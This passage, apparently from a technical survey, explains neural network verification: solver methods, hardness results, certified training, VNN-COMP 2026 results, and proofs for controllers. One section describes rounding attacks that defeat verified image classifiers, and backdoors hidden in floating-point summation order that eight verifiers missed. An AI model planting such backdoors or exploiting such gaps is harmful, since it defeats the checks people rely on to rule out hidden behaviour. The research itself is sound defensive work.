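3. Now x₁ + x₂ must be 1.5. Setting x₁ to 1.5 would exceed its limit, so use x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.5.
4. This makes x₁ − x₂ equal to 0.5, so h₂ must be 0.5 and y becomes 2. Every equation now holds.

The search found a valid input without considering any cases. In their experiments, Katz and colleagues split on a unit only after repairing it five times. They compared the method with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems that all had solutions, allowing four hours per problem. Reluplex solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the others, the optimisation package Gurobi, solved three and ran out of time whenever a problem required splitting. Marabou now combines a similar search with the kinds of bounds described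 above.

The methods compare as follows on the small network:

| Method | Upper limit on y | Sound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval propagation | 4 | Yes | No |
| Linear bounds (CROWN family) | 3 | Yes | No |
| Branch and bound | 2 | Yes | Yes, if it can keep splitting |
| Exact encodings (Reluplex, integer programming) | 2 | Yes | Yes |

Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks because once every unit is fixed as on or off, only linear arithmetic remains, which solvers can handle exactly. The "yes" entries for soundness assume exact arithmetic, but most tools round their numbers.

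### Why the cost can explode

Each unstable unit can double the number of cases, so n of them can produce 2ⁿ cases. Each aircraft network has 300 ReLU units, so if all of them were unstable, there could be 2³⁰⁰ cases, a 91-digit number.

Not all of these combinations can occur, because the inputs that turn one unit on may always turn another off. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) gives a limit on how many can. With d inputs and k hidden layers of at most n units each, the number of regions in which the network follows a single linear formula grows no faster than n^(kd). For the small network this is 2² = 4, which is the exact number. For an aircraft network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, it is about 10⁵¹, ignoring constant factors. This is far below 2³⁰⁰ but still too many to check one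 by one. The limit is much higher for networks that process images, because every pixel adds at least one input.

Good bounds can avoid nearly all of this work. To prove the rule about an intruder straight ahead, Reluplex needed an average of about 1,240 splits and 11 minutes per network. Katz and colleagues often found that after they split on about a tenth of the units, the tighter bounds settled all the others. But the number of splits depends heavily on the property. The rule about a distant, slower intruder took over 1.5 million splits and four and a half days in total for the 41 networks where the proof succeeded.

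### What the hardness results mean

Katz and colleagues also proved that this kind of difficulty is unavoidable in general. Deciding whether any input to a ReLU network satisfies a given set of linear constraints on the network's inputs and outputs is NP-complete. A proposed solution is easy to check, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which none is known. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

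The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has variables that are true (1) or false (0) and a list of clauses, such as "a or b or c", that must all hold. One ReLU unit is enough to test a clause:

1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three variables is 1, and 0 if none is. "Not a" is 1 − a. The results for all n clauses add up to n exactly when every clause holds, so determining whether the output can reach n also determines whether the puzzle has a solution.

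But a network's inputs can also be fractions. If every variable is 0.5, each clause scores 1, and every puzzle appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added units that were supposed to keep the inputs close to 0 or 1, but the condition they wrote down also allows 0.5. One fix is to require |x − 0.5| = 0.5, using two ReLU units to compute the absolute value. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof and showed that the result stands. It also showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

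No verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every network unless many famously hard problems turn out to be easy. A counterexample is always easy to check by running the network on it, but a proof that none exists may be extremely long.

But the theorem is about the worst case. Like Rice's theorem, it doesn't rule out proofs about particular networks, or fast verifiers, such as interval propagation, that sometimes return "don't know". The same theorem applies to solvers for logic puzzles, yet they often handle large practical problems well.

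*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that adding a little random noise to a hard network's weights does not, in general, make the network easy to verify, so the difficulty is not limited to rare, exact combinations of weights. The proof builds networks from logic puzzles in which either all the clauses can hold at once or at least a tenth must fail. The difference between the networks' highest outputs in these two cases grows with the size of the puzzle, so small random changes to every weight almost never change the verification result. An algorithm that quickly verified the noisy networks could therefore also quickly tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

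Soltanalian also describes a simpler network that shows where the difficulty comes from. Imagine dividing people into two teams so that as many pairs of rivals as possible end up on opposite sides. Give each person an input between 0 and 1, and for each pair of rivals add

ReLU(xᵢ − xⱼ) + ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ) = |xᵢ − xⱼ|

The largest possible output is the largest number of pairs that any division separates, which is 2 for three people who are all rivals. Proving that the output never exceeds some number means proving that no division separates more pairs than that, which is a classic NP-hard problem. The weights are all 1 or −1, so the difficulty doesn't depend on finely tuned values. Soltanalian does not claim that the networks people train in practice are usually hard to verify.

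Verification can also be hard for networks with few inputs. Froese and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption about how hard logic puzzles are, no method can do much better in the worst case than going through the regions one by one. The exponent in the running time has to grow with the number of inputs, even for a network with one hidden layer. For deep networks, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

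### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a "loss", a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. Certified training computes this loss from guaranteed bounds on the outputs, so that it reflects the worst output the bounds allow for any small change to the input. This tends to move the weights towards values for which the bounds are tight.

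For example, replacing the small network with ReLU(2x₁) leaves the maximum at 2, and interval propagation now finds that maximum immediately because nothing cancels. But for the inputs (0, 1), the original gives 1 and the replacement gives 0. If 1 was the right answer, the change has made the network easier to verify but less accurate.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare four methods of certified training. The oldest, called IBP after interval bound propagation, uses the loss

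κ × (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) × (worst-case loss from interval bounds)

Training usually starts with κ = 1 and lowers it gradually, while the permitted change to the input grows from zero to its full size. CROWN-IBP uses tighter linear bounds for the output. MTL-IBP mixes the worst-case loss with the loss on adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs chosen to fool the network. SABR applies interval bounds only to a small region around such an example. Because this leaves out some of the permitted inputs, SABR's training loss guarantees nothing, and a separate verifier has to check the finished network. Oddly, the best results come from methods that rely on crude interval bounds instead of training with tighter ones.

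Making a network verifiable greatly reduces its ordinary accuracy. One of the tests uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and allows each colour value to change by up to 8 steps out of 255. Kaulen and colleagues set out to consider only networks with at least 40% ordinary accuracy and 25% certified accuracy on this test. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier can prove that the network gives the right answer under every permitted change. Ordinary networks classify well over 90% of these photographs correctly, but without this guarantee.

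Progress has also been slower than published results suggested. For the larger changes, all four methods perform about equally well, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that there has been little improvement since IBP was introduced. For changes of at most 2 steps, the newer methods do better. SABR generally gives higher ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP gives slightly stronger guarantees. Researchers commonly choose training settings using the same images they report results on. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings using separate images, every method did worse.

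Certified training makes verification faster, and most of the benefit comes quickly. Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit for each image from 1,000 seconds to 100 and found the same set of best trade-offs on CIFAR-10. The shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208 for the networks trained with MTL-IBP for the smaller changes. They suggest aiming for networks that can be verified quickly, instead of spending more computing time on the few images that remain undecided.

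### Verifying a network in pieces

A verifier can run out of memory, as well as time, on a large network. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025), Duong, Shriver and colleagues tested two leading verifiers, αβ-CROWN and NeuralSAT, on image classifiers made of repeated blocks of layers. On a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, both could handle networks of up to nine blocks but ran out of memory on larger ones.

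Their own system, CoVeNN, cuts the network into pieces and passes each to an existing verifier. With two pieces, it needs a statement γ about the values at the cut and two proofs:

- If the input is in the permitted region, the first piece's output satisfies γ.
- If the second piece's input satisfies γ, the final output meets the specification.

Together the two proofs establish the specification for the whole network, and the verifier never has to hold both pieces in memory at once. Finding γ is the hard part, because the second proof fails if γ is too weak and the first fails if it is too strong.

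CoVeNN uses ranges for γ, which it finds by trial and correction. Duong and colleagues give an example with two values at the cut. A quick calculation guarantees that the values lie within ±5 and ±10, but those ranges are too wide for the second proof. In a sample of inputs, the values stay within ±2 and ±4, but other inputs might push them outside those ranges. CoVeNN therefore tries ranges in between, ±3 and ±5. The verifier can't prove that the values always stay within these, but the bounds it computes show how far to widen them. Both proofs succeed with ±4 and ±7.

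The method is sound if the underlying verifier is sound, but it isn't complete, and it never produces a counterexample. It has the same weakness as interval propagation, because ranges at the cut can't express how the values depend on one another. Cutting the small network from earlier just before the final addition would, at best, give h₁ and h₂ ranges of 0 to 2. The second piece would then have a maximum of 4, and no amount of correction could prove that y stays below 2.5. The proof would need a different cut or a γ that linked the two values.

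Even so, the practical gains were large. Duong and colleagues tried to prove 140 robustness properties across seven networks, with up to an hour for each:

| System | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| αβ-CROWN alone | 11 |
| NeuralSAT alone | 14 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT, without correcting the ranges | 45 |
| CoVeNN with αβ-CROWN | 59 |
| CoVeNN with NeuralSAT | 95 |

CoVeNN split the largest network, which has 110 layers, into three pieces and proved 13 of the 20 properties, while neither verifier proved any on its own. Correcting the ranges made no difference for this network, so the gain came entirely from splitting it. The benefit also depends on whether memory is the problem. On the smallest image classifier, which fits in memory whole, CoVeNN and NeuralSAT each proved 11 of the 20 properties. Across all seven networks, 42 properties remained unproved. Duong and colleagues found no counterexample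 to any of them, so nobody knows whether they are true.

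## How far do today's verification tools reach, and can their verdicts be trusted?

Every year since 2020, researchers have compared their verifiers at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. In July 2026 the best tool settled 94% of the problems in the main track, including every problem about a network with 138 million parameters. Frontier models are thousands of times larger than that network. Eight of the 13 tools received penalties for wrong or unsupported verdicts. Even a correct proof about a network may not hold on the computer that runs it.

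### How the competition works

A VNN-COMP problem consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. All the tools read the same files, in one standard format for networks and another for specifications. The organisers group related problems into benchmarks. The time limits in a benchmark may total at most six hours, so a benchmark with 100 problems can allow an average of 3.6 minutes per problem.

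The organisers run every tool themselves on rented computers that all cost about the same. Each team chooses between a machine with 64 processors and one with fewer processors and a graphics card. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong verdict, and scores zero if it reaches no verdict. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

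People who compare verification tools usually don't know the right answers in advance. If one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample to see which tool is right. If no tool finds a valid counterexample, they accept the proof.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems:

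| Place | Tool | Problems settled | Share | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,991 | 59% | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,776 | 53% | 1 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 14 |

α,β-CROWN, which combines the CROWN bounds with branch and bound, proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. It had also won the year before, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. That edition was smaller, with eight teams, 16 benchmarks in the main track and nine in an extended track.

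Vibecheck is a new verifier that Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University made in two months by having Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, write the program. It beat tools that research groups had developed for years, including Bak's earlier verifier, nnenum, which came eleventh. AI has evidently made it much quicker to build a good verifier.

NNV, from Vanderbilt University, came fifth. Its latest version, NNV3, also handles video classifiers and graph neural networks, which process data about connected things such as the nodes of a power grid. It can prove that a property still holds under small changes to a network's weights as well as to its inputs, which is useful if a chip stores the weights imprecisely.

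### What the 94% means

These problems are not a random sample from the networks people use. Nearly a third come from one benchmark, safeNLP, whose networks have only about 4,000 parameters. Without safeNLP, α,β-CROWN's share drops to 91%. The entrants vote on which benchmarks go into the main track, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24. Teams can also tune their tools to particular benchmarks, which Ladner and colleagues would like to reduce.

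Many of the problems are also easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool, settled almost half of them. It looks for a counterexample and then tries linear bounds, without splitting the problem into cases.

Networks produced by certified training, which makes them easier to verify, are a harder test. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, took six image classifiers trained this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images for each, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It reached no verdict on 5% of the 60,000 problems overall, and on 14% of the problems for one network.

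Undecided images make it hard to compare networks. α,β-CROWN proved that a standard-sized network classified 66% of its test images robustly, against 60% for a wider version. But it left about 7% of the images undecided for the standard network and 14% for the wider one. The true figures could be as high as 73% and 75%, so these results don't settle which network is more robust.

On some older problems, though, tools have become much faster and can settle more cases. In 2017, Katz and colleagues needed days of computing to prove some of the rules for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and they left several questions without a verdict. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 problems about these networks within a limit of about two minutes each. α,β-CROWN settled many of them in about two seconds each.

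The new specification format also lets tools compare a network's outputs for two different inputs, which they must do to check fairness or monotonicity. One benchmark in the extended track contains 50 claims that an aircraft network is monotonic, and four tools found counterexamples to all 50.

### Using many processors at once

The cases in branch and bound don't depend on each other, so a graphics card can compute bounds for many of them at once. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and CORA all do this. The eight highest-placed tools in 2026 all ran on the machine with a graphics card.

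If each split doubles the number of cases, a thousand times as many processors can handle only about ten more splits in the same time, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Better bounds can save far more work by settling a case before the verifier has to split it. Extra processors still help a great deal when a problem is only slightly too big, or when there are thousands of separate properties to prove.

### Why parameter count is a poor guide

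The largest network in the competition is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, each of which says that certain changes to the pixels of a photograph won't alter the network's answer. But the same tool struggled with some networks that are a tiny fraction of that size:

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | No verdict |
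|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 2,700 to 12,288 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| ACAS Xu aircraft networks | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
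| Stability of a small drone | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |

The difficulty of verification depends heavily on how much of the input is allowed to change. Some of the VGG-16 specifications let only one pixel vary. Most of the network's units then barely change, so they stay either on or off, and a verifier can treat them exactly. Other specifications let every pixel vary, which makes verification harder unless the permitted change is very small.

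The lattice networks are easy for a different reason. The biggest has 67 million parameters, but many are zero and it has only two inputs. SobolBox, a tool that mostly tests a well-spread sample of inputs and can't prove anything, gave the right verdict on all 32 problems.

The functions inside a network also affect how hard it is to verify. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, multiply values that both depend on the input. If two such values are always equal and lie between −1 and 1, their product can't be negative, but a verifier that tracks only their ranges has to allow for a product of −1. Errors like this build up quickly. The α,β-CROWN team deliberately made the competition's vision transformers small, with two or three layers each, and changed part of the design to make verification easier. α,β-CROWN still reached no verdict on 77 of the 200 problems,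 although each value in the image could change by only 1 step out of 255. The team had already removed the problems that simple bounds could prove, so this result overstates how hard a typical image would be to verify.

No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks. These networks round many of their internal values to +1 or −1, so a tiny change to the input can make a value jump, and a straight line approximates a jump poorly.

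The drone network is the smallest in the table, yet only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck could prove anything about it. Its specifications cover wide regions of possible states instead of a small region around one input.

A benchmark from the aerospace company Collins has by far the most inputs, about 1.2 million. Tools settled all six of its problems, but only by finding counterexamples, which is usually much easier than finding a proof.

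Frontier models are difficult in nearly all of these ways at once. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16, and some later models have more than a trillion. GPT-3 is also a transformer, with 96 layers rather than two or three. A language model runs its network once for each token it produces, adding that token to the next input, so a proof about a whole answer would have to cover hundreds or thousands of runs.

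The competition includes text in its safeNLP benchmark. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then uses 30 of those numbers to sort the sentence into one of two classes. The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model.

### Wrong verdicts

Verifiers are complicated programs, and they have bugs. The 2026 penalties ranged from one each for α,β-CROWN and CORA to 955 for Agate, an early version of a new tool. A last-minute bug had spoiled Agate's counterexamples. NeuralSAT solved 963 of the 1,080 safeNLP problems correctly, but its 86 penalties there canceled all its points for that benchmark.

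These numbers include cases where a tool failed to supply a valid counterexample, so they don't show how often a tool wrongly reported that a property holds. That mistake would be more dangerous, and the competition may well miss it. SobolBox's developer calls the tool's claims that properties hold "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still accepted 204 of these claims because no other tool found a counterexample.

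On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123 and Vibecheck 111. Yet ACT came tenth overall, and on another image benchmark, CIFAR-100, it proved 35 properties while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may be unusually good with transformers, or some of its proofs may be wrong. We can't tell which from the results, because the α,β-CROWN team had removed the problems for which an ordinary search finds a counterexample. The team warns that this version of the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers.

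Other benchmarks are designed to catch mistakes. One consists of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, converted into networks much as Katz and colleagues did to prove that verification is hard. Another, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples designed to escape ordinary search methods. α,β-CROWN found 45 of them, Vibecheck 39 and PyRAT 7. The winner's only penalty and eight of NeuralSAT's came from this benchmark.

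Developers can also test a verifier by running the network. If the verifier reports that an output never exceeds 3, but the network outputs 3.2 for some input, the verifier has a bug. ACT includes such a check, which can reveal errors but can't show that there are none.

### What rounding does to a proof

Some disagreements between verifiers come from arithmetic. Proofs usually treat a network's values as exact real numbers, but computers store most of them as floating-point numbers, which have limited digits. In earlier competitions, the organisers accepted counterexamples that slightly missed the specification, so a proof and a counterexample could both count as correct for the same problem.

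In 2026 the organisers required the input to meet the specification exactly. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the organisers didn't penalise other tools for reporting a proof. They also specified which version of the software computed the output, since another version might give a slightly different answer. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because even their reference program rounds its results.

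Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can be large enough to break a proof. The common 32-bit format can store every whole number up to 16,777,216. Beyond that, it skips the odd ones. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 therefore gives 16,777,216 again, and the order of a sum matters:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

Now take the small network from the previous section, whose output y never exceeds 2, and call the sum above s. Someone could add one more unit, so that the network computes:

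y + 5 × ReLU(1 − s)

In exact arithmetic, s is 1 and the new unit adds nothing, so the output still never exceeds 2.5, as specified, and a verifier can prove this. But a 32-bit computer that adds from left to right gets 0 for s. The unit then adds 5, and the output can reach 7.

Verifiers that account for rounding move every lower limit down and every upper limit up to the next number they can store. In this example, such a verifier would calculate that 16,777,216 + 1 lies between 16,777,216 and 16,777,218, so s lies between 0 and 2. This range includes the 0 that the computer actually gets, so the verifier would not report the specification as proved.

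That works only if the verifier adds in the same order as the computer that will run the network. If it does the subtraction first, it gets exactly 1 and proves the specification. The same happens if it uses 64-bit numbers, which can store 16,777,217. In both cases, its result is correct for the network computed with exact arithmetic, but not for the deployed one.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they always contain the outputs of the deployed network. They prove that the usual ways of computing bounds don't guarantee practical soundness when the order of addition can vary. The order often varies on real machines because software divides long sums among many processors in ways that depend on the hardware, the software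 library and how many inputs the network handles at once. Finding the order that gives the most extreme result is probably NP-hard.

### Verified networks that failed

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that attackers can exploit rounding even in an ordinary network that nobody has tampered with. They used MIPVerify, a verifier that is complete in theory, and image classifiers trained to be robust. Their attack has three steps:

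1. Darken a photograph until the verifier only just calls the network robust for it. Darkening it by a further ten-millionth would change the verdict.
2. Use the verifier to find the permitted image for which the right answer has the smallest lead over the others.
3. Change the pixels of that image at random by up to 0.0000002, until rounding errors push a wrong answer into the lead.

The result is an image that the network misclassifies, although the verifier has reported that no such image exists. Jia and Rinard produced such images for five ways of computing the same layers, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics card. Each method rounds differently, so each needed its own images.

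An attacker has to choose such images very carefully, and they are unlikely to turn up by accident. Proving that the right answer's score always exceeds every other score by more than the largest possible rounding error would also defeat the attack, but that would require a guaranteed limit on the error.

That limit may be large if the attacker can choose the weights. Szász and colleagues planted backdoors, triggered by sums like the one above, in a network that reads handwritten digits. The altered network normally reads 98.11% of the test images correctly, but when the sum comes out differently, the backdoor changes its answers and accuracy falls to 0.11%. With one of these networks, the same software on the same graphics card had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

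They then ran eight verifiers on the altered networks, in ten configurations. One of the eight was β-CROWN, which α,β-CROWN builds on. Every configuration missed a backdoor that depends on whether the computer uses 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, and another that depends on a rare order of addition, although that order didn't occur in any of the eight environments they tried. All ten configurations caught the backdoor with the easiest sum.

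Szász and colleagues also tested a 2021 attack by Dániel Zombori and colleagues, which exploits rounding inside the verifier instead of on the deployed machine. It targets the general-purpose optimisation software that some verifiers use. The attack fooled three of the eight configurations that gave a result, and all three rely on such software. It did not fool the verifiers that used only bound propagation.

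Rounding probably poses little risk to a developer who trains a network honestly, proves its properties with a comfortable margin and runs it on known hardware. The backdoors matter more when the developer didn't make the network, or doesn't trust whatever made it. A proof would be especially valuable then, to rule out hidden behaviour, but the backdoored networks pass verification and then misbehave.

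### Proving things about the deployed network

Cordeiro and colleagues call the difference between the mathematical network and the running one the "implementation gap". One way to close it is to fix every detail of the computer's arithmetic, including the order of operations and the number format, and have the verifier follow the same steps. Szász and colleagues say that bound propagation would then be practically sound. But the proof would apply only to that set-up, so a software update that changed the order of addition would invalidate it. Developers would also have to give up some of the freedom that makes graphics cards fast.

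Another option is to quantise the network, replacing its weights and other values with integers. Jia and Rinard point out that this avoids floating-point errors altogether. Adding integers gives the same result in any order, as long as the sums aren't too large for the computer to store. The proof would have to rule out such overflow, which caused the bug in Bentley's binary search. Quantising also changes the network slightly, so the proof must be about the quantised version.

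One can also verify the program that runs the network instead of an idealised description of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces 912 test problems for this purpose, each with a known correct verdict. The problems are C programs, ranging from a single activation function to a whole network, so general software verifiers can read them directly.

### Proofs that another program can check

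None of this protects against bugs in the verifier. VNN-COMP checks each counterexample by running the network, but has no such check for proofs. When α,β-CROWN reported 1,982 proofs, the organisers had to accept each one unless another tool found a counterexample.

A verifier could instead output a certificate along with its verdict. For branch and bound, this would be the list of cases with the multipliers that settle each one, as in the small example of the previous section. A separate program would then do two things:

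1. Confirm that the cases together cover every permitted input.
2. Multiply and add the inequalities for each case, using exact fractions, and confirm that they contradict each other.

The checker doesn't have to search for anything or decide where to split, so it can be a short program that people can read or even formally verify. It also doesn't matter how the verifier found the multipliers. If a bug or rounding error has made them unusable, the contradiction won't appear and the checker will reject the certificate. An error in the verifier could then prevent a proof but couldn't make a false property look proved. This would especially help AI-written tools like Vibecheck.

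The main drawback of certificates is their size, because each one needs an entry for every case. Reluplex needed over 1.5 million splits to prove just one of the aircraft rules. Exact fractions are also much slower to compute with than floating-point numbers, and graphics cards aren't built for them. The leading verifiers get much of their speed from these cards, so producing and checking certificates for networks as large as VGG-16 could take a lot of computing time.

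Researchers have worked on verifiers that produce proofs for neural networks since at least 2022, and Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. Such a proof would still cover only the network as computed in exact arithmetic. To cover the deployed network as well, the proof's inequalities would have to describe the computer's actual arithmetic, which is much easier if the network uses integers.

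## Can a neural network that controls a machine be proved safe?

A proof about a network, even one that accounts for rounding, covers a single run with one input and one output. A network that controls a machine runs repeatedly, and each action changes the next input. A steering command that looks harmless can put a car in a position where no later command can prevent a crash. A proof that such a system is safe must model the machine as well as the network and cover the whole sequence of steps. Researchers can do this when the network is small and the machine's state can be described with a dozen numbers or fewer.

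### From one step to all of them

Suppose x is how far a machine has drifted from the middle of a track, and it must stay between −1 and 1. At each step the network reads x and outputs a correction N(x), so the next position is

x′ = x + N(x)

The network has learned to correct about half of the drift each time. Using the bounding methods described earlier, a verifier proves that

|N(x) + 0.5x| ≤ 0.1 whenever |x| ≤ 1

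In other words, N(x) is within 0.1 of −0.5x. The next position is therefore 0.5x plus an error of at most 0.1, so |x′| ≤ 0.6. This is inside the range where the bound holds, so the same argument applies to every later step and, by induction, the machine never leaves the track.

The verifier only had to examine single runs of the network, and the rest of the proof was algebra. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses this idea to replace a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step with a neural network. If engineers design the original controller to tolerate errors of a certain size, and the network provably stays within that distance of it, the safety guarantee also holds for the network. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) moves the algebra into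 a proof assistant, where the bound on the network appears as an assumption. Another approach is to work backwards from a safety proof for the machine to a specification for the network. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, describes how Teuber and colleagues did this for aircraft. They started from a proof that certain manoeuvres keep aircraft apart and derived a specification that guarantees safety for unlimited time for any network that meets it.

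Now suppose the example includes wind, and gusts can move the machine by up to 0.3 per step. The proof still holds, because |x′| ≤ 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. If gusts can move the machine by 0.5, |x′| can be as large as 1.1. The machine may then be off the track, where the verifier never checked the network, so the induction fails. The verifier's result about the network is still true, but the safety proof also depends on how accurate the model of the machine is.

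Sometimes the model of the machine is itself a trained network. One example is the benchmark on the stability of a small drone in the previous section's table. Ladner and colleagues explain that its equations of motion come from a shallow network trained to imitate the drone's physics, which makes the problem easier for verifiers. The 68 proofs therefore apply to this network's approximation of the drone's physics.

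### Following every possible path

Reachability analysis computes where the machine could be after each step. In the example without wind, the machine starts within 1 of the middle, then is within 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and so on, approaching 0.2. With gusts of up to 0.5, a machine that starts exactly in the middle is within 0.6 after one step, 0.9 after two and 1.05 after three. The analysis therefore proves the machine safe for two steps but doesn't settle whether it is safe after the third.

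Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the general step as

x′ = x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ

Here x is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, and δ is the length of the time step. F describes how the machine moves by itself, u is the network's output, B describes how that output acts on the machine, and ε is any disturbance within stated limits.

Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so tools use simpler shapes that are sure to contain them. If the larger shape avoids every unsafe state, the machine does too. If the shape contains an unsafe state, the result is inconclusive, since the machine might never reach that state.

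The excess grows with time. If a square of possible positions turns by 45 degrees at each step, an upright box around the turned square has sides about 1.41 times as long. If the tool then turns that box and draws a new one around it at every step, the sides are 32 times too long after ten steps, although the real square never grew. Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, starts with boxes of this kind. Where these boxes are too loose, it keeps linear formulas in the starting state across many steps, much as CROWN does across layers, and splits the hard cases.

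They tested it on 12 problems. Eight had true specifications, and it proved six of those. It took 79 seconds on a model of a steered vehicle, while of two older tools with a similar design, one took over an hour and the other four and a half hours. CORA, which uses more flexible shapes than boxes, took 13 seconds.

### Certificates for unlimited time

A reachability proof that covers ten seconds doesn't show that the machine is safe after that. Lyapunov and barrier certificates can cover all future time, because each is a function whose value limits which states the machine can reach at every step.

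A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy that keeps running down. Write g(x) for the state that follows x, and x* for the state where the machine should settle. The conditions are:

- V(x*) = 0, and V(x) > 0 everywhere else.
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for some κ between 0 and 1.

Since V shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step, the machine must approach x*. For a controller that outputs exactly −0.5x on the track, V(x) = |x| works with κ = 0.5.

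The conditions need to hold only in a region that the machine can't leave. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, express this requirement as a single statement that an ordinary network verifier can check. The statement is that for every x in a box, either V(x) ≥ ρ, or V shrinks as required and the next state is still in the box. If this holds, a machine that starts in the box with V below ρ stays there and settles. Their version for disturbances adds a term of at most v to the second condition and requires v/κ ≤ ρ. On the track, ρ is 1 and v is the network's error plus the gust. Gusts of 0.3 give v/κ = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which passes, and gusts of 0.5 give 1.2, which fails.

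Barrier certificates concern safety instead of settling. One chooses a function h that is positive inside the safe region and zero on its edge, and proves that throughout the region

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

for some positive α. The machine may approach the edge, but the closer it gets, the more slowly h may fall, and at the edge h can't fall at all. A barrier certificate doesn't show that the machine does anything useful, since a parked car satisfies it.

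Proofs that a machine settles at x* often leave out a small region around that point, because the required decrease in V there is so small that computers struggle to confirm it. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) leaves out such a region and acknowledges that the result doesn't prove that the machine settles exactly at x*. The network on the track has the same limitation, because its error of 0.1 can keep the machine wandering anywhere within 0.2 of the middle. *LLM2Cert* (2026) discusses a controller that Zhou and colleagues had certified in 2022 with a disc of radius 0.1 left out. The system was supposed to settle at the centre of the disc, but that point wasn't a resting point.

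### Certificates that are themselves networks

Finding V or h by hand is hard for anything complicated. Researchers long searched among polynomials, but one can also train a second network to be the certificate. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) describes a loop:

1. Train a network V to meet the Lyapunov conditions at a set of sample points.
2. Have a solver search the whole region for a point where V fails them.
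3. If it finds one, add that point to the samples and train again. If it proves that there is none, stop.

In its worked example, the third network passes. The proof depends only on the solver's final check, so nobody has to trust the training. *LLM2Cert* applies the same principle to language models, which propose certificates for a solver or the proof assistant Lean to check.

These certificates are easier to check than to find, but checking them can still take a lot of computation. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports that checking that V decreases took less than a second for a pendulum. For a drone that moves in a vertical plane, it took one to two hours on an ordinary processor and five to eight minutes on a graphics card. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) states that most methods assume full knowledge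 of how the machine moves, and that many rely on solvers that scale poorly to deep networks.

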